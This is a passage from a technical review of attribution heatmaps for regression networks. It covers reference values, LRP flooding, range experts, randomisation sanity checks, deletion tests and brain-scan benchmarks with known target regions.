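Conservation cannot help to choose between root points, because they all give the same total. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) draws a related distinction for classifiers between changing the baseline image, which changes the total to be explained, and changing the path between the same two images, which only moves credit between pixels. Switching root points also only moves credit, even though it replaces the baseline image.

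Averaging over many root points reduces the dependence on any one of them but takes much more computation. Another option is to use an edited version of the same picture as the baseline. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses such counterfactual images as baselines for integrated gradients in medicine.

A third option keeps the original baseline and changes the function. Letzgus and colleagues clip everything below the reference value to zero:

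$$g^+(x) = \max(0,\, f(x) - \tilde{y})$$

In the auction, $g^+$ is 0 with no bidders, 100 with bidder 1 alone, 0 with bidder 2 alone and 100 with both. The Shapley values are now 100 for bidder 1 and 0 for bidder 2, as they should be. Clipping works only when the reference value lies between the baseline's output and the prediction. For example, if a black baseline scores 40, clipping can't explain why a face scored 52 and not 60.

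Letzgus and colleagues acknowledge that clipping also introduces some bias. With a black baseline and a reference of 45, the clipped scores in the three-patch model are 8.5 for the eyes, 2 for the mouth and −3.5 for the hair. Adding the hair always lowers the prediction by seven years, whichever other patches are present, but in half of the possible orders it is added while the predicted age is still below 45, and it scores zero.

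Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the neurons layer by layer, needs no starting image, so there is no root point to choose. Subtracting $\tilde{y}$ changes only the constant in the last neuron, and LRP usually leaves constants unexplained. The map would therefore stay essentially the same, with the reference value left over as an unassigned remainder. To solve this, Letzgus and colleagues propose two ways of changing the network itself.

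### Retraining

The first remedy trains a second network $\hat{g}$ to reproduce $g$, using only training images whose outputs fall within a chosen band around the reference value:

$$\mathcal{E}(\theta) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(\hat{g}(x_n;\theta) - g(x_n)\big)^2 \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\tau^- \le g(x_n) \le \tau^+\}$$

The last factor is 1 for images inside the band and 0 for the rest. Training could satisfy this objective by lowering the constant in the last neuron, without changing the map. Letzgus and colleagues recommend freezing that constant so that the earlier layers have to change.

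Retraining produces an explanation of a different network. If the retraining data are too narrow, the second network may learn shortcuts that the original did not use. It may also lose shortcuts that the original did use, and the map would then hide a fault in the original. Retraining also requires the original data or very similar data, and a new training run for every reference value.

Their own chemistry experiment demonstrates this risk. They explained a network that predicts the energy needed to pull a molecule apart into atoms, then retrained it with a reference value based on molecules that have only single bonds. The new maps distinguished strong bonds from weak ones much more clearly, and the two networks had similar errors, of 0.017 and 0.015 electronvolts. But when the researchers stretched one bond in a molecule, the first network predicted a drop of 1.45 electronvolts and the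 second a drop of 2.46. The training data contained no stretched molecules, so similar errors on those data did not guarantee similar predictions for stretched ones.

### Restructuring and flooding

The second remedy rewrites the last two layers without any training, so that the network returns exactly $f(x) - \tilde{y}$ for every image. It requires a layer of ReLU neurons followed by a linear output, which the age network has. Its output is $\sum_j w_j a_j + b$, and the reference value becomes a set of reference activations $\tilde{a}_j$:

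$$y - \tilde{y} = \sum_j (a_j - \tilde{a}_j)\,w_j + b, \qquad \text{where } \sum_j \tilde{a}_j w_j = \tilde{y}.$$

Infinitely many sets of activations satisfy the second equation, so the problem of choosing a root point returns inside the network. Letzgus and colleagues choose by a rule that they call flooding:

$$\tilde{a}_j = \max(0,\, a_j - t)$$

The method adjusts $t$ until the activations $\tilde{a}_j$ produce the reference value. It then explains the remainder, $a_j - \tilde{a}_j$, which is each neuron's output capped at $t$. The cap removes mostly coarse effects, assuming that large activations represent coarse effects and small ones represent fine differences.

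The auction can be written as a network with three neurons, each of which has an output weight of ½:

$$f = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1+x_2)^+ + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1-x_2)^+ + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_2-x_1)^+$$

For bids of 1100 and 900, the neurons return 2000, 200 and 0, and the price is 1000 + 100 + 0. The first neuron represents the average bid and the second the difference between the bids. With $t = 100$, the reference activations are 1900, 100 and 0, and half their sum is 1000, as required. Subtracting these from the original activations leaves 100, 100 and 0. After weighting, the average and the difference each get 50, compared with 1000 and 100 before.

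Before LRP can continue, the layer below needs one more change. Each ReLU neuron $\rho(z_j)$ now has $\tilde{a}_j$ subtracted from its output, which can make the result negative, and the standard LRP rules do not cover such a neuron. An identity replaces it with three ordinary ones:

$$\rho(z_j) - \tilde{a}_j = \rho(z_j - \tilde{a}_j) + \rho(-z_j) - \rho(-z_j + \tilde{a}_j)$$

For the difference neuron, $z = 200$ and $\tilde{a} = 100$, and both sides equal 100. If $z$ were 50, the left side would be 50 − 100 = −50 and the right side 0 + 0 − 50 = −50. If $z$ were −30, the left side would be −100 and the right side 0 + 30 − 130 = −100. The identity holds for any input, so the predictions are unchanged. In the age network, the layer grows from 256 neurons to 768.

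In the auction, LRP now has to pass the two amounts of 50 down to the bidders. A rule that keeps only positive contributions splits the 50 from the average in proportion to the bids, into 27.5 and 22.5. It gives all of the 50 from the difference to bidder 1, because bidder 2's bid reduces the difference. The totals, 77.5 and 22.5, are closer to 100 and 0 than the result of rescaling, but bidder 2 still receives more than a fifth of the profit.

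| Explanation of the auction | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, reference 0 | 650 | 450 | 1100 |
| Shapley values, reference 1000 with clipping | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| First row rescaled to 100 | 59.1 | 40.9 | 100 |
| Flooding, positive contributions only | 77.5 | 22.5 | 100 |
| Flooding, positive weights multiplied by 3.5 | 92.8 | 7.2 | 100 |
| Flooding, simplest LRP rule | 302.5 | −202.5 | 100 |

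The last three rows differ only in the LRP rule. Under the simplest rule, bidder 2's bid counts heavily against the difference neuron, which produces two large scores of opposite sign. The choice of rule therefore matters at least as much here as the choice between flooding and rescaling.

Higgs and colleagues explain that each LRP rule corresponds to a reference point for every neuron, and that different rules move the neuron's inputs toward that point in different ways. The positive-only rule leaves opposing inputs unchanged, so the explanation omits them. They caution that this can distort the balance between opposing effects in regression, although they consider the rule suitable for finding what drives extreme values. A user who chooses a reference value of 40 has therefore set only one of the references involved.

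The choice of reference activations matters too. Reducing all three activations by the same percentage also satisfies the equation, and gives exactly the rescaled scores. Assigning the whole 1000 to the average neuron gives 100 and 0 under the positive-only rule. Those scores are right, but finding them required knowing what the neuron represents, and nobody knows that for the 256 neurons in the age network. Flooding is a guess that does not require this knowledge.

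The guess works less well if a coarse effect is spread over many neurons with small outputs, because the cap then leaves most of the effect in place. Letzgus and colleagues suspect this happens in larger networks. In their tests, restructuring had a greater advantage over rescaling with 20 neurons than with 256.

### Tests on small datasets

Letzgus and colleagues compared both remedies with clipped Shapley values on the five small datasets from the previous section. Three were synthetic, including an auction with eight bidders, and the other two contained records of diabetes patients and Boston house prices. They tested three reference values on each dataset and repeated every experiment ten times.

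Compared with rescaling, retraining reduced the error by 17% and restructuring by 22%. The gain from restructuring ranged from about 15% on the auction data to 34% on one of the other synthetic datasets, and the gain from retraining ranged from 3% to more than 27%. Both methods beat rescaling in all 15 comparisons, and restructuring beat retraining in nine of them. Subtracting an equal share of the reference value from every input did far worse, with errors up to 47 times those of random scores.

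The improvements are consistent, but substantial error remains. On the same scale as before, where random scores have an error of 1, restructured explanations average about 0.28, and the worst result is 0.61.

None of the five datasets contains images, and all have far fewer inputs than the age network's 120,000. Clipping also restricted the test to predictions above the reference value, so the results do not cover questions such as why the network returned 52 and not 60. The results also do not cover the LRP rules used for the face network. The tests multiplied positive weights by 3.5 in the first layer, as in the second-to-last row of the table. For faces, Letzgus and colleagues used the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers and, in the layers above, a close relative of the simplest rule.

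### Three faces and three reference ages

For the face demonstration, they restructured the age network with reference values of 10, 40 and 80 years. They then explained its predictions for three photographs of people aged 1, 50 and 96, which gave nine heatmaps.

With a reference of 10, the 96-year-old's whole face was red, meaning that every feature raised the predicted age. With a reference of 80, the red was mainly around the eyes. The 50-year-old's map was nearly blank with a reference of 40, and Letzgus and colleagues concluded that the network had found nothing in the face unusual for the person's age group. Conservation would also tend to produce a pale map in this case, because the attributions must add up to only about ten years.

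The baby's map mainly highlighted the eyes for a reference of 10. As the reference rose, the area around the hairline and hat became more important, and the network seemed to treat the hat as a sign of greater age. Letzgus and colleagues suggest that the hat may look like white hair, but the paper reports no test of this. They could have tested it by recolouring the hat and running the network again.

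The hat result might also come partly from the method. For references above the prediction, Letzgus and colleagues modified the flooding rule to bring out activation patterns associated with higher ages. The modified rule subtracts $t$ from neurons that lower the predicted age and adds $t/4$ to neurons that raise it:

$$\tilde{a}_j = \begin{cases} \max(0,\, a_j - t) & \text{if } w_j \le 0 \\ a_j + t/4 & \text{if } w_j > 0 \end{cases}$$

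The factor of a quarter is a design choice, and another factor would give different reference activations. All three of the baby's maps and the 50-year-old's map for a reference of 80 depend on this factor. As the reference rises, $t$ also rises, and the formula adds more to every age-raising neuron, including neurons that did not respond to this photograph. The numerical tests did not include this version.

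The nine maps change with the reference value in a way that makes sense, but three photographs, chosen as representative, are too few to show that the maps are correct.

### Range experts

Letzgus, Müller and Montavon, three of the original authors, later tested the idea on faces more thoroughly in *XpertAI* (2024). Their method divides the output scale into bands and explains each band separately. A "range expert" for each band returns the part of the prediction that falls within it. With bands 38.5 years wide, a predicted age of 84 is split into 38.5 + 38.5 + 7. Explaining the last 7 years shows why the prediction is above 77, and a user can combine bands to ask other questions.

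In the auction, the Shapley values for the band from 0 to 1000 are 550 and 450. For the band above 1000 they are 100 and 0, the same as with clipping. Adding the bands gives 650 and 450, so the ordinary explanation was correct but combined two answers.

Using the same kind of age network, the researchers averaged LRP maps over people with predicted ages above 77. The ordinary map was red around the eyes and mouth. In the map for the band above 77, the eyes stayed red but the mouth turned blue, especially the lips and teeth. They checked this by pasting in the eyes or mouth of the average face, which looks younger. Replacing the eyes consistently lowered the predicted age, while replacing the mouth raised it for many of them.

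This check is better evidence than the three photographs because it used the network's predictions directly and covered a whole group of people. It supports the change of sign, though not for everyone in the group. A pasted mouth can also leave visible edges, and the network may respond to those.

They also ran a numerical test on images of handwritten 4s, 5s and 6s placed along a scale from 0 to 1. They scored each explanation by how the prediction changed as they replaced pixels in order of attribution. Range experts raised the average score from 0.40 to 0.56 for LRP and from 0.93 to 1.00 for integrated gradients with an average image as baseline. Integrated gradients scored much higher without range experts than LRP did with them, so the attribution method mattered more on this task than the treatment of the reference value.

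For integrated gradients, a range expert is a clipped copy of the output and needs no training. For LRP, the researchers had to train a surrogate for the last layers, which brings back the main risk of retraining. They warn that an overfitted surrogate gives unfaithful attributions. They randomly switched off neurons during training to discourage the surrogate from relying on features the original network did not use.

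To compare the explanations with known amounts, the researchers added power losses to a wind turbine's records, using a formula to calculate the loss when a turbine does not face the wind squarely. Ordinary LRP systematically overestimated these losses, and the scores from range experts were much closer on average. Letzgus (2024), in *XAI for understanding deep neural networks in regression*, presents range experts as an extension of retraining and restructuring, and applies such explanations to turbine monitoring.

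### Reference values in later studies

Some later studies avoid the problem by building a reference value into the model. Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, predicted age from brain scans and fixed the final constant in each network at the average age of the dataset. The rest of the network then had to predict how far above or below that average a person's age was. In their LRP maps, positive scores are evidence that someone is older than average, and negative scores are evidence that someone is younger.

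This is simple and needs no flooding, but it can explain a prediction only relative to the average. Explaining why the model returned 70 and not 65 would require another remedy. The word "average" also requires care. The participants' mean age was 57.3 and their median age was 63, so a 60-year-old is older than the mean but younger than at least half of the group.

Some output scales, unlike those for age or ratings, have a natural reference value. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the argument of Letzgus and colleagues when explaining a model that controls simulated muscles. The model's outputs run from −1 to 1, and 0 means that a muscle's activation should stay the same, so 0 is an obvious reference value.

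Researchers still apply classification methods without choosing a reference. In the Grad-CAM maps that Re Depaolini and Hasson made for authenticity ratings, red regions push the rating up, but the maps do not show what the rating is high or low compared with. Grad-CAM uses gradients, so subtracting a reference rating would not have changed the maps.

A single reference value also assumes that the output lies on a line, but some image regression models predict directions or rotations. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) includes a model that estimates the time of day from a photograph of a plant. If its prediction moves from 23:50 to 00:10, plain subtraction gives a change of 23.67 hours, when the real change is 20 minutes. Measuring the change around the 24-hour clock fixes this case. For rotations in three dimensions, Bin Zaqy and Bent prove that any single number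 summarising the prediction has points where it does not reflect small changes.

In a test on a model that estimates how objects are rotated in photographs, researchers deleted the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the prediction moved. It moved 13.8 degrees further, on average, when the pixels were chosen by a method that tracks every direction of change than when they were chosen with a single-number summary.

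## How can a heatmap be tested for faithfulness?

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a network that predicts age, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. Some tests change the model and check whether the heatmap changes too, while others change the image and check whether the prediction changes as the heatmap implies. Almost all the published results come from image classifiers. The main exceptions below are a weather model and two tabular datasets.

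### Scrambling the weights

Replacing an age-prediction network's trained weights with random numbers makes its predictions meaningless, so a map that explained the old predictions should change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test maps for classifiers. They randomised networks layer by layer, from output to input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In a second version of the test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

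The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed the weight test because its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomized. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Such a map would look convincing on a face, where the eyes, mouth and hairline have strong edges.

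Integrated gradients and input times gradient gave mixed results. In their maps of a bird photograph, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had become random, but the signs were scrambled almost at once. The rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, but stayed high when they used absolute values. This is because random slopes, as in the three-patch model, scramble the signs of input times gradient, but a black patch still scores zero and bright patches still tend to get the largest scores. The sign matters for a predicted age, so a test of an age network should compare signed maps. Integrated gradients passes on signed maps, according to a reply by two of its inventors that Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) cite in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*.

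Later work showed that the test is a poor way to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed, so the earlier failure depended partly on the task.

Binder and colleagues found that the test favors noisy heatmaps. A low similarity score counts as good, and a map of random noise gets about the lowest score possible. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps to explain why they do so well on the test.

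Binder and colleagues also showed that a faithful map should not change completely when the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers remain intact. Suppose that the features for the eyes are ten times as active as an equal number of features for the wall behind the person. If the next layer gets random weights, their theorem implies that the wall has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more than the eyes to a given neuron. The eyes still matter to the randomised network, so a faithful map should still highlight them. When they instead blurred the highest-scoring patches and measured the drop in the output, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients. They recommend using the randomisation test only as a pass-or-fail check. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) follows this advice in part, citing these shortcomings and using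 the test only as a complementary diagnostic.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reran the weight test with current software. The table gives its results for the original VGG-16 classifier, which is also the backbone of the age network. Each number compares the maps before and after full randomisation, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Method | Similarity of pixel ranking, ignoring sign | Similarity of edges in the map |
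|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| LRP, close to the simplest rule | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| LRP, extra weight on positive contributions | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| LIME | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| KernelSHAP (approximate Shapley values) | 0.08 | 0.87 |

LIME and KernelSHAP keep nearly the same edges because the borders of their superpixels come from the photograph, not the network. A neat outline of someone's eyes in a LIME map is therefore no evidence that the network detected them. The two LRP rows show that a result for LRP means little unless the rule is specified. Results also vary with the network. On ResNet-50, another common classifier, the randomised model no longer responded to the superpixels at all, and the LIME map was blank.

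*GeoXplain* (2026) tested maps for Aurora, a weather forecasting model with numerical outputs. The maps from all four methods collapsed once the whole network was randomised. This is only weak evidence that the methods are faithful, because a random network may barely respond to its input, in which case any method that measures that response will give a blank map. Sarpong and Commey point out that a method can pass both the weight test and the label test and still be uninformative.

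### Shifting the pixel values

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, had earlier approached the problem from the opposite side, with two networks that make identical predictions and so should have identical maps. They added a constant $m$ to every input and adjusted the constant term in each first-layer neuron to cancel it:

$$w^\top(x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

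Everything after this step is the same in both networks. The three-patch model can be rewritten in the same way. If software stores brightness on a scale from −1 (black) to 0 (white) instead of 0 to 1, the equivalent model is

$$f = 56 + 20a + 10b - 14c.$$

The example photograph becomes (−0.25, −0.6, −0.5), and the prediction is still 56 − 5 − 6 + 7 = 52 years. The explanations do not all stay the same:

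| Method | Eyes, mouth, hair on the 0 to 1 scale | Eyes, mouth, hair on the −1 to 0 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 20, 10, −14 | 20, 10, −14 |
| Input times gradient | 15, 4, −7 | −5, −6, +7 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 15, 4, −7 | −5, −6, +7 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 15, 4, −7 | 15, 4, −7 |

Input times gradient reverses all three signs even though the face and the predicted age are the same. Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in a classifier of handwritten digits. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed, while input times gradient and LRP failed. Integrated gradients passed with a black baseline but failed with a baseline of zeros. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method it averaged. Passing one test establishes little, since Guided Backpropagation passes this test but fails the original weight test.

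Shifting the inputs by a checkerboard image, which changes different pixels by different amounts, made integrated gradients fail with a black baseline too, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmap.

These failures occur because the baseline no longer represents the same picture, since zero meant black on the old scale and means white on the new one. If the user shifts the baseline along with the photograph, the shift cancels in $x - x'$ and integrated gradients passes the test, even with the checkerboard. It is easy to use the wrong baseline by accident. Software for VGG-16 usually subtracts an average colour from every pixel before the network runs, so a baseline of zeros is a flat, average-coloured picture instead of a black one. The algebra involves only the first layer, so it applies to both classifiers and regression models.

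### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test replaces a picture's pixels with a baseline colour, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and runs the unchanged network after each step. If the map is good, a classifier's probability for the class should fall quickly, so a small area under the probability curve is better. An insertion test adds the real pixels to a blank or blurred picture in the same order, and a large area is better. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) gives an example in which the deletion area for a photograph of an albatross was 0.27. This means, roughly, that the classifier stopped recognising the bird after 27% of the pixels were replaced.

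With a regression model, deleting a region can raise the output. In the three-patch model with a black baseline, the scores are 15 for the eyes, 4 for the mouth and −7 for the hair. Deleting the patches from largest to smallest absolute score lowers the prediction from 52 to 37 (eyes), raises it to 44 (hair), then lowers it to 40 (mouth). The area under this curve is hard to interpret, because a low area could mean that the map identifies the important regions or only that it ranks the age-raising regions first. The curve also ends at 40, whereas a classifier's curve usually ends near zero.

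Hama and colleagues instead order the features by signed score and measure the area between the curve and a straight line joining its ends. For this photograph, the line runs through 52, 48, 44 and 40.

| Order of deletion | Predicted age at each step | Total distance below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes, mouth, hair (highest signed score first) | 52, 37, 33, 40 | 22 |
| Eyes, hair, mouth (highest absolute score first) | 52, 37, 44, 40 | 11 |
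| Hair, mouth, eyes (lowest signed score first) | 52, 59, 55, 40 | −22 |

The first order gives the largest possible distance below the line, and the last gives the largest above it. Sorting by absolute score gives only half the maximum, although the scores are correct. In a model without interactions, random orders average zero, so zero is a natural point of comparison. The measure also works when the photograph and the baseline have nearly the same predicted age.

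When features interact, ranking them by their Shapley values can fail to give the best insertion score. Suppose that the eyes alone add 3 years to the predicted age, the mouth alone adds 2 and the hair alone adds 1, but the eyes and mouth together add only 3.5 because they carry overlapping information. The Shapley values are 2.25 for the eyes, 1.25 for the mouth and 1 for the hair, so the test inserts them in that order. The cumulative increases after each step are 3, 3.5 and 4.5 years, which sum to 11. Inserting the hair before the mouth gives 3, 4 and 4.5, which sum to 11.5, a higher score even though the Shapley values are correct. Hama and colleagues conclude that Shapley values and insertion scores measure different things, so a small difference in insertion scores is not evidence of an error. Their experiments used house prices and particle physics data, not images. KernelSHAP did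 best overall, and integrated gradients came close with much less computation.

Deletion and insertion also use only the order of the scores. The rescaled gradients from earlier, 15, 7.5 and −10.5, put the patches in the right order and get the full 22, although they give the mouth nearly twice its true amount. This is a serious weakness for regression, where the amounts are supposed to be in years. Another common test deletes pixels one at a time and calculates the correlation between their scores and the changes in the output. The rescaled gradients also do well on this test, with a correlation of 0.97. A stricter test would delete a region and compare its total score with the change in years. Even then, a difference could come from interactions between regions instead of a faulty map.

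### Why the scores can mislead

A half-deleted face is unlike anything in the training data. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, warn that a classifier may misclassify the deleted pixels as another object, and that its output then fluctuates for reasons unrelated to the heatmap. The problem may be worse for networks that predict age. Damaging a picture often lowers a classifier's confidence in the original class, as expected, but there is no expected direction for a predicted age, and a network could predict 25 or 60 for a face with black holes.

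Filling in the deleted pixels differently doesn't fully solve the problem. Blurred pixels look more natural, but the network may still recognise what was there, in which case the test underestimates their importance. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) delete at most 15% of the pixels to keep the images closer to normal, so their deletion test evaluates only one end of the pixel ranking.

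The tests can also rank methods differently. Nieradzik and colleagues compared four methods on one photograph. Guided Integrated Gradients, which adapts its path between the baseline and the photograph to the model, came first on deletion but third on insertion. A version with a blurred baseline came first on insertion.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) studied one small classifier in depth. The scores depended on whether they replaced deleted pixels with the average colour or with random colours, and on whether they deleted the most or the least important pixels first. They concluded that the tests measured different kinds of faithfulness. Gevaert and colleagues confirmed this with more tests on eight datasets, and found that results on one dataset did not necessarily hold on another.

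Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, compared eight methods using six network designs and four datasets. The rankings often differed sharply between settings but stayed highly consistent between versions of a network saved during the same training run. So a ranking may be stable for one network and one test but still be a poor guide to another network. Anyone explaining a model that predicts age should run the tests on that model instead of relying on a ranking from object classifiers.

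Maps also depend on settings that users often leave at their defaults. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, varied these settings for several methods on 1,735 photographs. LIME gave a different map when they changed only the random seed. Occlusion maps changed with the size of the patch, and SmoothGrad maps changed with the number of noisy copies. These changes did not show up in scores averaged over the whole dataset, so a method can have a stable benchmark score and still give unstable explanations of individual pictures, which matters to a person questioning the age predicted from their own picture.

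Bansal and colleagues also found that smoothing can hide differences between models. They compared an ordinary classifier with one trained to resist small changes in its input. The similarity between the two models' maps was 0.24 with plain gradients and 0.38 with Guided Backpropagation for the ordinary classifier. SmoothGrad also made the ordinary classifier's maps look more like the other model's, and the resemblance increased with the number of noisy copies. A cleaner map may therefore contain less information about the particular network.

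### Proposed repairs

ROAR (remove and retrain) retrains the network on pictures with the highest-scoring pixels removed, so that the holes are no longer unfamiliar. If the heatmap scores the important pixels highest, the retrained network should do much worse. The method takes a lot of computation, and Gevaert and colleagues object that it tests a different network. Because the retrained network can switch to other parts of the picture, and can even learn from the shape of the holes, ROAR measures where the data contain information rather than what the original network used.

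ROAD (remove and debias) avoids retraining by replacing the removed pixels with noisy estimates based on neighbouring pixels. Its developers reported more consistent rankings, but Duan and colleagues found it no better than simple baselines once they included more varied models and datasets.

Nieradzik and colleagues replace deletion with small adversarial changes. They use the gradient to shift every pixel by 1 to 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, in the direction that lowers the probability of the class. They then restore the original pixels in order of attribution and record how quickly the probability recovers. The images stay close to normal throughout. Across 15 combinations of dataset and classifier, this test ranked methods more consistently than deletion and insertion did, and it was the only one to pass all their checks with deliberately uninformative maps. SmoothGrad ranked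 first among 16 methods.

The test could be adapted to age by shifting the pixels to lower the prediction, but it would then reward a different property, sensitivity. In the three-patch model, a shift of 0.02 darkens the eyes and mouth, brightens the hair and lowers the predicted age by 0.88 years. Restoring the eyes raises it by 0.4 years, the hair by 0.28 and the mouth by 0.2. These amounts depend only on the slopes, so they would be the same for any photograph and any baseline. This bias towards sensitivity may be part of why SmoothGrad won. Like the gradient, the test would largely miss deep wrinkles whose effect has levelled off.

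## Do heatmaps find the right region when the right region is known?

Researchers can check a heatmap against a known correct region if they choose a prediction task in which only one part of the image contains the answer. This is more direct than deletion tests and weight tests, which are done without knowing what the correct heatmap looks like. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, built such tasks for networks that predict numbers from brain scans. They used unaltered MRI scans of about 45,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health research database.

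### One network, two accounts

A disagreement between heatmaps motivated Siegel and colleagues. They had trained a network to predict age from brain scans and wanted to know how it handled scans of people with multiple sclerosis, a disease that damages brain tissue. Such networks usually overestimate patients' ages. They compared the heatmaps of 142 patients with those of healthy people matched for age, sex, education, income and several other characteristics.

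The methods gave conflicting results for the ventricles, fluid-filled cavities that widen as the surrounding tissue shrinks. In maps from LRP, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, the ventricles contributed more to the predicted age in patients than in healthy people. In maps from SmoothGrad, input times gradient and DeepLift (which compares each neuron's output with its output for a baseline image), they contributed less. The LRP maps suggest that the network treats the damage as if it were ageing, while the SmoothGrad maps suggest that it has learned to ignore the damage. The results split the same way when the researchers retrained the network from a different random start.

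Siegel and colleagues say that the two accounts can't both be true. The maps conflict less than the accounts do, because SmoothGrad would give very wide ventricles a score near zero if further widening no longer changed the prediction, even if their width had already added several years to it. But DeepLift doesn't have this weakness, and it agreed with SmoothGrad.

*Brain Structural Saliency Over The Ages* (Taylor, Shock and colleagues, 2022) had already reported a milder version of the problem in a brain-age network with an average error of 6.55 years. LRP marked the ventricles, while DeepLift marked the tissue around them. Taylor and colleagues suggest that LRP shows what widens with age and DeepLift shows what shrinks. Both descriptions fit the anatomy, so plausibility doesn't help us choose between them.

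### Building a target that depends on one region

Ordinary brain measurements make poor test targets because they are correlated with each other. People with a small hippocampus often have wide ventricles, so a network trained to predict hippocampal volume might use the ventricles instead. If a heatmap then marks the ventricles, either the attribution method is wrong or the network does use them.

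Siegel and colleagues removed what the regions have in common. For the hippocampus, they started from 99 measurements of structures beneath the cortex and dropped all those of the hippocampus. They then ran a principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with combined scores $p_1, p_2, \dots$, ordered by how much of the variation between people each one captures. One of these scores might mostly reflect head size, for example. Finally, they used linear regression to predict the raw volume $v$ from the first $K$ scores and kept what was left over:

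$$c = v - \Big(\beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k\, p_k\Big)$$

The corrected volume $c$ is how much larger or smaller the hippocampus is than expected from the rest of the brain. The researchers made ten such targets. They chose $K$ by eye, using maps of where the brightness of the scan correlated with $c$. $K$ was between 15 and 75 for structures beneath the cortex and between 100 and 425 for regions of the cortex.

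To check the targets, the researchers blanked out the region in every scan and trained new networks on the altered scans. The last two columns of the table show how much of the correlation lay in or near the region before and after the correction.

| Target | R² with whole scan | R² with region blanked out | Correlated points in or near region, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.74 | 0.00 | 15% | 100% |
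| Putamen, brightness | 0.74 | 0.00 | 16% | 97% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.72 | 0.04 | 11% | 90% |
| Caudate, volume | 0.88 | 0.03 | 14% | 99% |
| Lateral ventricle, volume | 0.71 | 0.00 | 42% | 97% |
| Brain stem, volume | 0.77 | 0.31 | 10% | 45% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.51 | 0.00 | 8% | 60% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.27 | 0.00 | 7% | 52% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.41 | 0.00 | 6% | 97% |
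| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.46 | 0.00 | 13% | 96% |

For nine of the ten targets, the networks could predict almost nothing without the region. The exception is the brain stem, and Siegel and colleagues attribute this to its many connections and its large, distinct shape. The two thickness targets are also less localized than the others, since 40% and 48% of the correlated points lie outside the region, although those points alone were no use for prediction.

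The size of the blanked-out area also affects what the test can show. The companion manuscript on the targets gives the margin around each region as 20 millimetres in its main text but 2 millimetres in its appendix. If 20 millimetres is right, the test shows only that the signal is somewhere in the region or its surroundings, and for a small structure such as the caudate, the surroundings are much bigger than the region itself.

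### Four stages and three measures

The first of four stages used the ten corrected measurements. In the second, the researchers invented two diseases, each defined by two regions. A person had the first disease if the gyrus rectus had a large area (above the 60th percentile) and the caudate had a small volume (at or below the 40th). The networks classified 83% and 80% of people correctly. About 75% of people in each dataset were healthy, so the networks did only somewhat better than always answering "healthy" would have.

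The third stage used real damage, small white-matter lesions linked to stroke and dementia, and a network predicted their total volume with an R² of 0.93. The correct region differed for each person and came from an automatic outline of their lesions. The fourth stage was ordinary brain-age prediction, where nobody knows the correct region, so the researchers counted how many of the 17 highest-scoring regions in each person's map were among 17 regions that earlier research had linked to ageing. This overlap measures only how plausible a map is, since a network could predict age accurately from other regions.

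Their main measure was relevance mass accuracy, the share of the total score that falls inside the correct region:

$$\text{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{region}} |R_i|}{\sum_i |R_i|}$$

They also ranked all brain regions by their scores in each map. The true positive rate is the share of cases in which the correct region ranked in the top three. The false positive rate is the share of cases in which points more than two centimetres from the correct region scored above the 99th percentile of the scores in and around that region.

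### What the maps found

SmoothGrad had significantly higher relevance mass accuracy than every version of LRP and Grad-CAM. The table gives the other two measures for eight of the targets. For LRP, it shows the lowest and highest rates among four common sets of rules.

| Target | False positives, LRP | False positives, SmoothGrad | True positives, Grad-CAM | True positives, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
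| Pallidum, brightness | 0.11–0.45 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Putamen, brightness | 0.26–0.48 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.41–0.72 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Caudate, volume | 0.29–0.59 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
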